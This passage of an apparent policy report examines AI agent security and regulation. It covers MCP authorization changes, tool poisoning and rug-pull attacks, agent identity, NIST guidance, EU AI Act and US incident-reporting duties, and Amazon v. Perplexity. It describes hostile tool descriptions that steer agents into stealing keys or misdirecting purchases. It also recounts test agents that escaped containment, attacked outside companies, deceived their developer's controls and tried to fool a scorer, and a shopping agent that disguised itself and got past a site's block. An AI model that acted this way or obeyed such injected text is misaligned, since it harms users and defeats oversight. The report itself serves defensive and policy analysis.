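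| 26 March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients can request further permissions as they need them |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which login service sent a response, and may not reuse credentials with another |

The March 2025 version gave remote servers a common login method but left some security gaps (AI Large Model Application Practice, *What's New in MCP 2025*). The June rule closed one of them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Before then, if Maria's agent also used a free price-comparison server, a dishonest operator of that server might have obtained a token that worked at the shop and ordered goods in her name. Under the new rule, a token for the comparison server does not work at the shop.

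The protocol's November 2025 changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025) help limit an agent to the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. The agent can start with permission to search, then request permission to order once Maria has chosen her shoes. In July 2026 the project dealt with mix-ups between login services, which an attacker could exploit when a client uses several of them. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), authorization takes up most of the time developers spend connecting to MCP.

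These rules are weaker than the word "must" suggests, because the 2025 versions made authorization optional and a server with no login could still conform. Those versions also directed local servers to take credentials from their environment, which is the ambient authority Goel warned about.

Since 2026, an extension listed on the Model Context Protocol blog has also let company administrators decide centrally which servers employees' agents may use. Employees then don't have to approve each connection, and the company can presumably withdraw access in one place. Maria has no administrator to do this for her when she shops at home.

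In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that no single vendor would control it. Amazon has since contributed an extension for long-running tasks. The transfer changed who owns MCP more than who works on it, since one of its inventors at Anthropic still helps manage its releases.

At the time of the donation, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the kits developers use to build clients and servers, four times the number at the start of the year. The project's release notes, published the same day, put the number at nearly half a billion. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the figures don't measure the number of users or agents, but they are good evidence that use grew very quickly.

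### Tool poisoning

A model relies on a tool's description to learn how to use it. In tool poisoning, the operator of a server hides a hostile instruction in that description. The security firm Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025. In its demonstration, a tool that appeared to add numbers caused a coding agent to read private keys from the user's machine and pass them to the server as an extra input. The approval screen showed the user a simplified version of the call.

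A poisoned tool can affect the agent without being used. Its description enters the prompt along with all the others, so it can change how the agent uses a legitimate tool. In Maria's case, the price-comparison server's description could make the agent have the shoes sent to a stranger's address. The shop's server would work as intended and record a valid order.

This is another form of prompt injection, and it may be harder to resist than an instruction on a web page. As with coding agents' rule files, the agent can't simply ignore the text, because it needs the description to use the tool.

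A description can also change after the user has approved it. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "rug pull" attacks, in which someone takes over an open-source MCP server and adds malicious behaviour. This puts users who install updates at risk. Unit 42 generally prefers servers run remotely by organisations the user trusts, and recommends checking the code of local servers again after every update. The advice is sensible, but users of remote servers have to trust the operator because they are no longer checking the code themselves.

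Clients could show users the full description, store a fingerprint of it and ask for approval again if it changes. Fingerprints would work better here than they do against malicious skill files on ClawHub, because an MCP client only has to detect that a description differs from the approved one. Detecting changes wouldn't help if the description was hostile from the start.

MCP also lets servers label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. These labels can warn the client, but a hostile server can label a destructive tool as harmless. A client therefore shouldn't relax its checks because of a label from a server it has no reason to trust.

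### The dispute over running commands

A client starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. An outsider who can alter those settings can choose the command. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security called this a flaw in the protocol's design. Anthropic regarded it as expected behaviour and held developers responsible for checking the commands.

Anthropic has a reasonable point. The feature is meant to start programs, and many other developer tools run commands from a settings file. The mistake happens when an application fills in those settings from a web form or a stranger's project without checking them, so on this view the application's developer has to fix it.

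The argument for changing the protocol or its official kits is that thousands of developers would otherwise have to remember the same check. SQL injection became less common largely because database libraries made the safe method easy to use. Anthropic itself got this kind of check wrong in the Claude Code settings flaw that Liu and colleagues listed. The kits could refuse unfamiliar commands by default, though that would break some legitimate set-ups. The present arrangement seems to be a design weakness even if the code works as intended. None of the changes announced in July 2026 restricts which commands a client may run.

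### What a borrowed login hides

Authorization rules help only if agents use them. The quickest way for Maria to let her agent shop is to give it her password, but then the shop's records will show only that Maria placed an order. If the agent buys the wrong size, or a planted instruction makes it buy gift cards, she can't prove that she didn't place the order herself. The shop also can't block the agent without blocking her.

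NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes this sharing of credentials as already common. The problem is most serious for payments and health records, where organisations need proof of who did what.

A useful record has to identify the agent, the person it acts for, what it may do and when that permission expires. In this example, the record would show that a particular agent acted for Maria, with permission to place one order of up to $120 at this shop before midnight. The shop could then block only that agent, refuse a $400 order, and reject a stolen token the next morning. Maria could see which orders the agent had placed.

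Most of the technology for this exists. Maria logs in to the shop herself, so the agent never receives her password. She sees what the agent is requesting, and if she agrees, the shop's login service issues a token, which the agent attaches to its order. The shop checks the token before charging her and keeps the details with the order.

Ordinary OAuth permissions are often as broad as "place orders", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express a limit such as $120. Another extension, DPoP, makes the agent prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. Engineers are still developing "transaction tokens", which would keep Maria's limits in place if her agent handed part of the job to another agent.

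Even a complete record can't ensure that the purchase is right. A hostile web page might lead the agent to buy a worse pair for $115, and the token would still be valid. The token would limit Maria's loss and show that the agent had placed the order, but it wouldn't show why. Two industry coalitions, in comments to NIST published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, wanted records to cover the context of a transaction as well as the limits on the agent's authority. That could help Maria in a dispute, but it would also give the shop more information about her.

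Browser agents are a larger gap. OAuth's blind spots, according to Unit 42, include agents that control a computer or browser as a person would. If Maria's agent clicks through the shop's ordinary website while she is logged in, it never has to request a token, and the shop may not be able to tell it from a human customer. NIST acknowledges in its post that consumer agents are harder to manage than company ones, and that work on binding agents' credentials to their users is at an early stage. It adds that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one.

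### NIST's year of consultation

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in January 2026 by requesting information on threats to agents, human oversight, secure development and monitoring, with replies due by 9 March. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues later summarised the replies for NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*.

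Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists companies and groups that broadly agreed that agents should have their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and access that a system can revoke at machine speed. They considered NIST's existing digital identity guidelines the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies, such as Okta, sell identity services and so have a commercial interest in agent identities. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed control than most current identity systems can provide.

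On 5 February NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper on a possible project about agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove it has the authority to take an action, how to link that action to a person's approval, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They propose to test existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, and to publish a practical guide based on systems built in the centre's laboratory.

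The proposed project covers agents inside companies, where the organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources, and perhaps personal agents, for later. Maria's purchase would fall outside the first phase because the shop has no control over her agent. Starting with the easier case makes sense for a laboratory demonstration, but it delays work on the agents that consumers already use to shop.

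The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed on 17 February. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes a programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and work on security and identity. CAISI scheduled listening sessions for April on barriers to adoption in finance, health care and education. It wants people to adopt agents "with confidence" and hopes to strengthen the US position in AI. Better security can serve both, but the two aims conflict when a safeguard makes an agent slower or less convenient.

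The identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. The demonstration was still only planned then. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that the centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, but has not yet written a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", US agencies' name for AI in general since the autumn.) In October NIST also published a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

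The government also needs the answers for its own agents. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quoted Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, as saying federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents.

Other NIST work is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes their recommendations to federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens. The guidelines apply to tokens generally, but following them should also reduce the damage from an agent that leaks one.

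On 9 November NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a new index of attacks on agents. The catalogue is intended to provide shared terms for future standards and guides. NIST is inviting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). Shared terms are useful groundwork, but companies that already deploy agents need more than that.

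### Guidance for three different readers

In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes well-known lists of software risks, issued a list of the ten main risks for agents. They include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, and rogue agents. A developer can check a design against the list. For Maria's purchase, that would mean looking for hostile tool descriptions and overly broad tokens.

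Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents is aimed more at managers. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and independence before deploying it, decide which steps need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and teach users what it can do. It places more emphasis than OWASP's list on who is responsible for the agent. A shop that followed it would have to decide who handles a complaint about a mistaken order and which orders a person should approve.

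*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST, CISA and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), has a narrower purpose. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices range from preparing technical controls to notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

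Several of the agencies' recommendations address failures in the summer's tests. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents, which OpenAI hadn't done well enough when it resumed its cyber tests in July. The agencies published their advice about twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so they can act much faster than the identity project has.

They define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits without instruction from the operator or an attacker. The definition covers OpenAI's agents well, but leaves out an agent that follows a poisoned tool description or a criminal's orders. Other security guidance covers those attacks, but a company would need to work out which guidance applies while still investigating the cause.

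Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices include coordination with affected parties, but they are voluntary and give a company such as Hugging Face no right to demand a warning or evidence from the laboratory whose agents attacked it.

| Document | Written for | What it requires |
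|---|---|---|
| OWASP list, December 2025 | Developers and security teams | Nothing |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Nothing beyond existing law |
| NIST identity paper, February 2026 | Companies, agencies and technology suppliers | Nothing; it requests comments |
| MCP specification, July 2026 | Makers of clients and servers | Conformity with its mandatory rules, for those who want to claim it |
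| NIST token guidelines, September 2026 | Federal agencies and cloud providers | Nothing by themselves; they are recommendations |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Developers and testers of highly capable agents | Nothing; they are voluntary |
| NIST catalogue of attacks, November 2026 | People who design, deploy, test or govern AI | Nothing; it is a draft |

Voluntary guidance can still influence what companies do. Pillsbury, a law firm, points out that NIST's frameworks often shape procurement standards and what supervisors expect of regulated firms such as banks. A large customer can also refuse to buy an agent whose maker ignores them. That gives suppliers to banks and government a reason to comply, but it puts less pressure on a free personal agent that people install at home. (Binding duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, are a separate matter.)

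MCP has more practical force than any of these government documents, because software that departs too far from the protocol won't connect. But this mainly enforces the message format, so a server with a misleading tool description can still connect.

### Whether early standards fix bad designs in place

A standard that spreads before its designers understand the risks may become impossible to repair because so many products depend on it. The 1982 email standard, for example, let a sender claim any return address, and engineers are still adding checks.

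MCP's history partly supports this worry. In March 2025 the project added batching, which lets a client combine several requests in one message, then removed it twelve weeks later. Its original method for remote connections has been much harder to retire. The March 2025 version replaced that method, but the project didn't formally deprecate it until July 2026, and then gave users another year to switch. Some systems may therefore still use it more than two years after its replacement appeared.

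Even so, the maintainers are still willing to make breaking changes. The July release removes sessions and the opening exchange between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls it the protocol's biggest update since its launch. Under a new policy, deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months. Companies need that time to update their systems, but it also keeps older and weaker designs in use. For instance, an older way for clients to register with login services is deprecated but still works.

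The designs behind tool poisoning and the dispute over commands are a harder test for the project, because it hasn't announced a replacement for either. Clients still give models tool descriptions written by the server's operator, and local servers still start from a command in the settings. Every new server built on these designs makes them harder to change.

Waiting for a better standard also carries risks, because people keep using agents in the meantime and share passwords and permanent keys with them. These are worse than an imperfect OAuth token and may be just as hard to get rid of later. NIST limits the danger of early mistakes by building on standards that engineers have tested for years. It could also recommend now that every delegated purchase record the agent, the person, the scope and the expiry, and leave the format open. Shops and agent makers could then change the technology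 without losing the record.

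## The EU AI Act's first agent cases and the duty to report incidents

Unlike NIST's voluntary guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies that break the Act's rules on AI models. Its first cases about agents arose from the test agents that attacked outside organisations that summer. These cases are awkward because legislators wrote most of the Act before agents were in common use and gave agents no category of their own.

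### How the Act sorts an agent

Under the Act, an agent consists of a model and a system built around it, each with its own rules. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The system is the finished product, including the harness and the tools.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Nemko Digital writes that providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects these providers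 to address loss of control and cyber offence, among other dangers. Both terms describe the summer's incidents well.

The rules for a system depend mainly on its purpose. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment and education. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and assess whether it complies with the Act before selling it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs, and put competent people in charge of oversight.

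The list of purposes doesn't reflect how much a system can do by itself. A program that only ranks CVs is high-risk, but a coding agent that can delete a company's live database is not, because software development isn't on the list. The high-risk rules would not have covered the Replit and PocketOS agents. Most of the Act doesn't apply to OpenClaw either, because the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, do something it prohibits or fall under its transparency rules. People who run an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

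Transparency rules apply to more agents. Since 2 August, providers have had to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is AI. This requirement should cover an agent that writes to strangers.

### One agent, first for email and then for hiring

Suppose a furniture company in Lyon uses a general office agent to sort email and draft replies. Neither use is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the company has few duties under the Act. Then a manager asks the agent to read the job applications in the inbox and pick the ten best. The software hasn't changed, but the new use is on the list, which includes analysing and filtering job applications.

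Whether the agent has become a high-risk system depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the agent's maker advertises it for hiring, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system and the furniture company is the deployer. If the maker sells the agent only for correspondence but the company uses it for hiring, the company takes over the provider's duties. Article 25 assigns those duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

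The furniture company would then have to document the system, test its accuracy and assess its conformity without access to the model inside it. The original maker normally has to provide information and technical access, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Makers therefore have a reason to forbid recruitment in their terms while still selling an agent that will rank applicants for anyone who asks. The law is least clear about a maker that advertises its agent for "any office task" and doesn't mention hiring.

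The manager could easily put the agent to a high-risk use without noticing. Filing applications by date is probably exempt under the Act as a narrow procedural task. Ranking the applicants probably isn't exempt, because a system that profiles people for a listed purpose is always high-risk. An agent told to "deal with the jobs inbox" chooses its own steps and might do either. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems until 23 June, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), but guidelines can't settle in advance which steps an agent will take.

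There is still a good argument for regulating by purpose. An unfair rejection harms an applicant equally whether a specialist program or a general agent did the ranking, and treating every email assistant as a recruitment tool would be excessive. Makers that don't want their agents used for hiring could build them to refuse to rank applicants, which would protect people better than a ban in the terms of use.

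Supervision is also divided between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office has sole authority over most systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that group. If the Lyon furniture company used an agent made by OpenAI, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a French authority would supervise the furniture company. If a start-up had built the agent on OpenAI's model, national authorities would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

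### The postponed high-risk rules

The furniture company has until 2 December 2027 to work this out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the uses the rules will now cover from December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

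The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards, which give providers a practical way to comply, were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs by more than it was worth. The Commission had proposed tying the new date to the readiness of these supports, but the final law sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman (2026). In a working paper from the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the standards may not be finished by then.

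The first argument against the delay is that the people these systems judge will wait another 16 months or more for protection. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply, but neither requires a provider to test a recruitment system before selling it. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay's effect on fundamental rights. The EU was also responsible for much of the unreadiness, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the delay.

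A less obvious drawback of postponing the date is that more systems will qualify for the grace period. A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The grace period may matter less for agents than for slower-moving products, because agent makers replace the underlying model every few months. But regulators will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change to the design.

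On balance, the delay is defensible for small deployers like the furniture company, which could hardly comply without standards or guidance, but harder to defend for large providers, which could have started with basic duties such as logging.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, as Soares (2026) explains. It now has what WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes as significant powers: it can demand information, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

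OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face twelve days before the powers took effect, and Anthropic's three cases also became public in July. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

The date of the first formal step is less certain. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When 'unreleased AI models' come into the law's view") reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on 29 August that the AI Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The first request reportedly focused on systemic risk, with the summer's attacks in mind. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on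 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over those attacks, and that the AI Office had found the documents they voluntarily handed over insufficient. The October report may describe a second round of requests or give more detail about the first.

According to Constantin's (2026) summary of Virkkunen's remarks in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, so a request is binding, although it is not an accusation.

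On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the investigations open on that schedule, they will begin five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a regulator using new powers. A decision on whether either company broke the law will take much longer.

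Limited staff and politics may slow enforcement further. The Next Web puts the enforcing unit at 36 people. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's rules for digital markets.

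### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

Both companies' agents attacked during tests, and the Act mostly does not regulate testing. The Commission therefore has to show that the law covers these attacks.

The Act's text gives the companies a strong argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as one that has been put into service, according to the Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions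 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The exemption is also sensible because legislators want companies to discover dangerous abilities before release and shouldn't make testing legally riskier than not testing.

Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions". This exception probably won't help the Commission, even though its wording seems to fit what happened. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and OpenAI did not intend to run such a trial.

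An unnamed Commission official made a different argument, that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the attack did have effects there. The exemption covers testing, and breaking into another company's servers tests nothing that the developer set out to measure. This is a reasonable view of the exemption's purpose, but it fits the Act's text poorly. A model reaches the market when somebody supplies it for distribution or use as part of a business, and stealing files from a company in the market is not supplying a model.

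The Commission has better arguments in other articles. The remaining 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The exemption covers only testing before release, so tests of Sol no longer qualified once OpenAI had placed it on the EU market. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Because it lists development separately, the duty seems to begin before release. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

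Both sides can cite recital 97, an introductory passage that guides interpretation of the Act but doesn't create duties. It says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it also repeats the exclusion for models used only for research before release.

The Commission therefore has a good case over Sol and a weak one over the research model. The case against Anthropic depends largely on whether it had released Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 in the EU before the runs in which they attacked. Its third model was unreleased, like OpenAI's research model. The duties were in force in July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so a fine for July's conduct alone would invite a court challenge. A fine for weak safeguards that continued after 2 August would be easier to defend.

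A victory that covered only released models would still leave a large gap, because companies use their most capable models internally first. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

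### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The same dispute affects the duty to report. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

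- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly meet any of these tests. Nobody was hurt, and the company shut the agents out within days. Losing control of servers and private code could count as serious harm to property, though the Act doesn't define "serious". If the stolen data included personal information about people in the EU, the attack may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

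The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. The Code gives companies five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. This category fits the Hugging Face case much better than anything in the Act's definition. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to stay silent.

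OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters disagrees, because he reads the duty as covering only models on the market. Voluntary reporting leaves this disagreement unresolved for the next company.

OpenAI's other incidents show how much the definition leaves open to interpretation. In September, independent researchers revealed that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had filed no formal report.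 According to the article, OpenAI also hadn't reported that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

Accounts of that second case conflict. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) writes that the Commission had confirmed a report about the German site. Euractiv is probably right, since it asked the Commission directly and published ten days after Hennis. Hennis's legal point holds in either case, because agents that filled a dormant wiki with messages caused none of the four kinds of harm, so the Act probably didn't require a report.

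Providers of high-risk systems that include agents will have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, so this duty will apply to few systems before December 2027.

### The American rules

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law avoids the EU's main difficulty because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it has released the model.

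California's difficulty is its definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of these happened at Hugging Face. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind is a model that uses deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

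OpenAI's agents tricked its package store into making forbidden requests and tried to fool the automated scorer, which looks a lot like deception against the developer. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking of a practice program, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the test was meant to provoke an escape. The last condition, that the behaviour shows a materially greater danger, is the most doubtful. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company without human direction suggest a greater danger, but the law gives no measure of "materially". A cautious developer would have reported the attack, though a developer would have a respectable defence for not doing so. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported it, because SB 53 keeps these reports out of public records.

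California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. According to Huxiu, these risk assessments and outside audits are an indirect way to regulate models during development. Huxiu also notes that a new Illinois law lists development among the activities it covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

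The US federal government has relied on companies' promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and the law firm Arnold & Porter describes its commitments as voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might discover an unreported incident, but none of the announced steps requires companies to report one. Federal officials also have powers that predate the accord. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October.

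| Rule | Was the Hugging Face attack reportable? | To whom | How soon | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | **Uncertain.** Stronger case for Sol than for the research model; harm may not be "serious" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach; **uncertain** for the research model | AI Office | 5 days for a first report | Yes, for companies that had signed |
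| California's SB 53 | **Uncertain.** Depends on "deception" and "materially increased" risk | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | **Uncertain**, for much the same reasons as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No reporting duty among the announced steps; **uncertain** whether later standards will add one | None announced | None announced | No; signed on 29 September |

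### When the clock starts

These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. If OpenAI learned of the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, the Code's five days ended on 25 July and California's fifteen on 4 August. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, so it would have met all of these deadlines if it had also told the authorities that day. By then, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own.

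An earlier report would have been far more useful. On 27 June an alarm led OpenAI's staff to the message board, and they let the test continue. A report within 72 hours would have reached a regulator by 30 June, eleven days before agents began running commands at Hugging Face. California's deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the commands began. But when staff found the message board, the agents had harmed nobody outside the company, so probably none of these rules would have required a report.

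The Code of Practice recognises near misses, as Hennis points out. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable, but they don't have to report near misses as incidents. Requiring such reports would burden companies and could overwhelm a 36-person unit with trivial alerts. A narrower duty would be easier to manage, such as reporting whenever an agent gains administrator control of a system meant to contain it. That test would have covered the events of 26 June without requiring anyone to decide how serious the harm was.

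## Amazon v. Perplexity and who answers for an agent's acts

Courts are using laws older than AI agents to decide who compensates people who lose money and which websites an agent may use. Reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't settle either question. The leading US case is Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The dispute is about whether an agent may use a customer's account when the customer agrees but the site objects.

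### From a warning letter to the appeals court

The two companies had clashed before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods for its subscribers through a few Amazon accounts it managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms.

Comet, released in July 2025, shops through the customer's own account. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of the dispute. Comet identified itself to sites with the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the agent from a person. Amazon objected on 4 August and put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours.

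Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. The CFAA makes it unlawful to intentionally access a computer without authorization, and victims as well as prosecutors can bring cases under it. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts while the case went on. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorization, whether or not the customers had given permission, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

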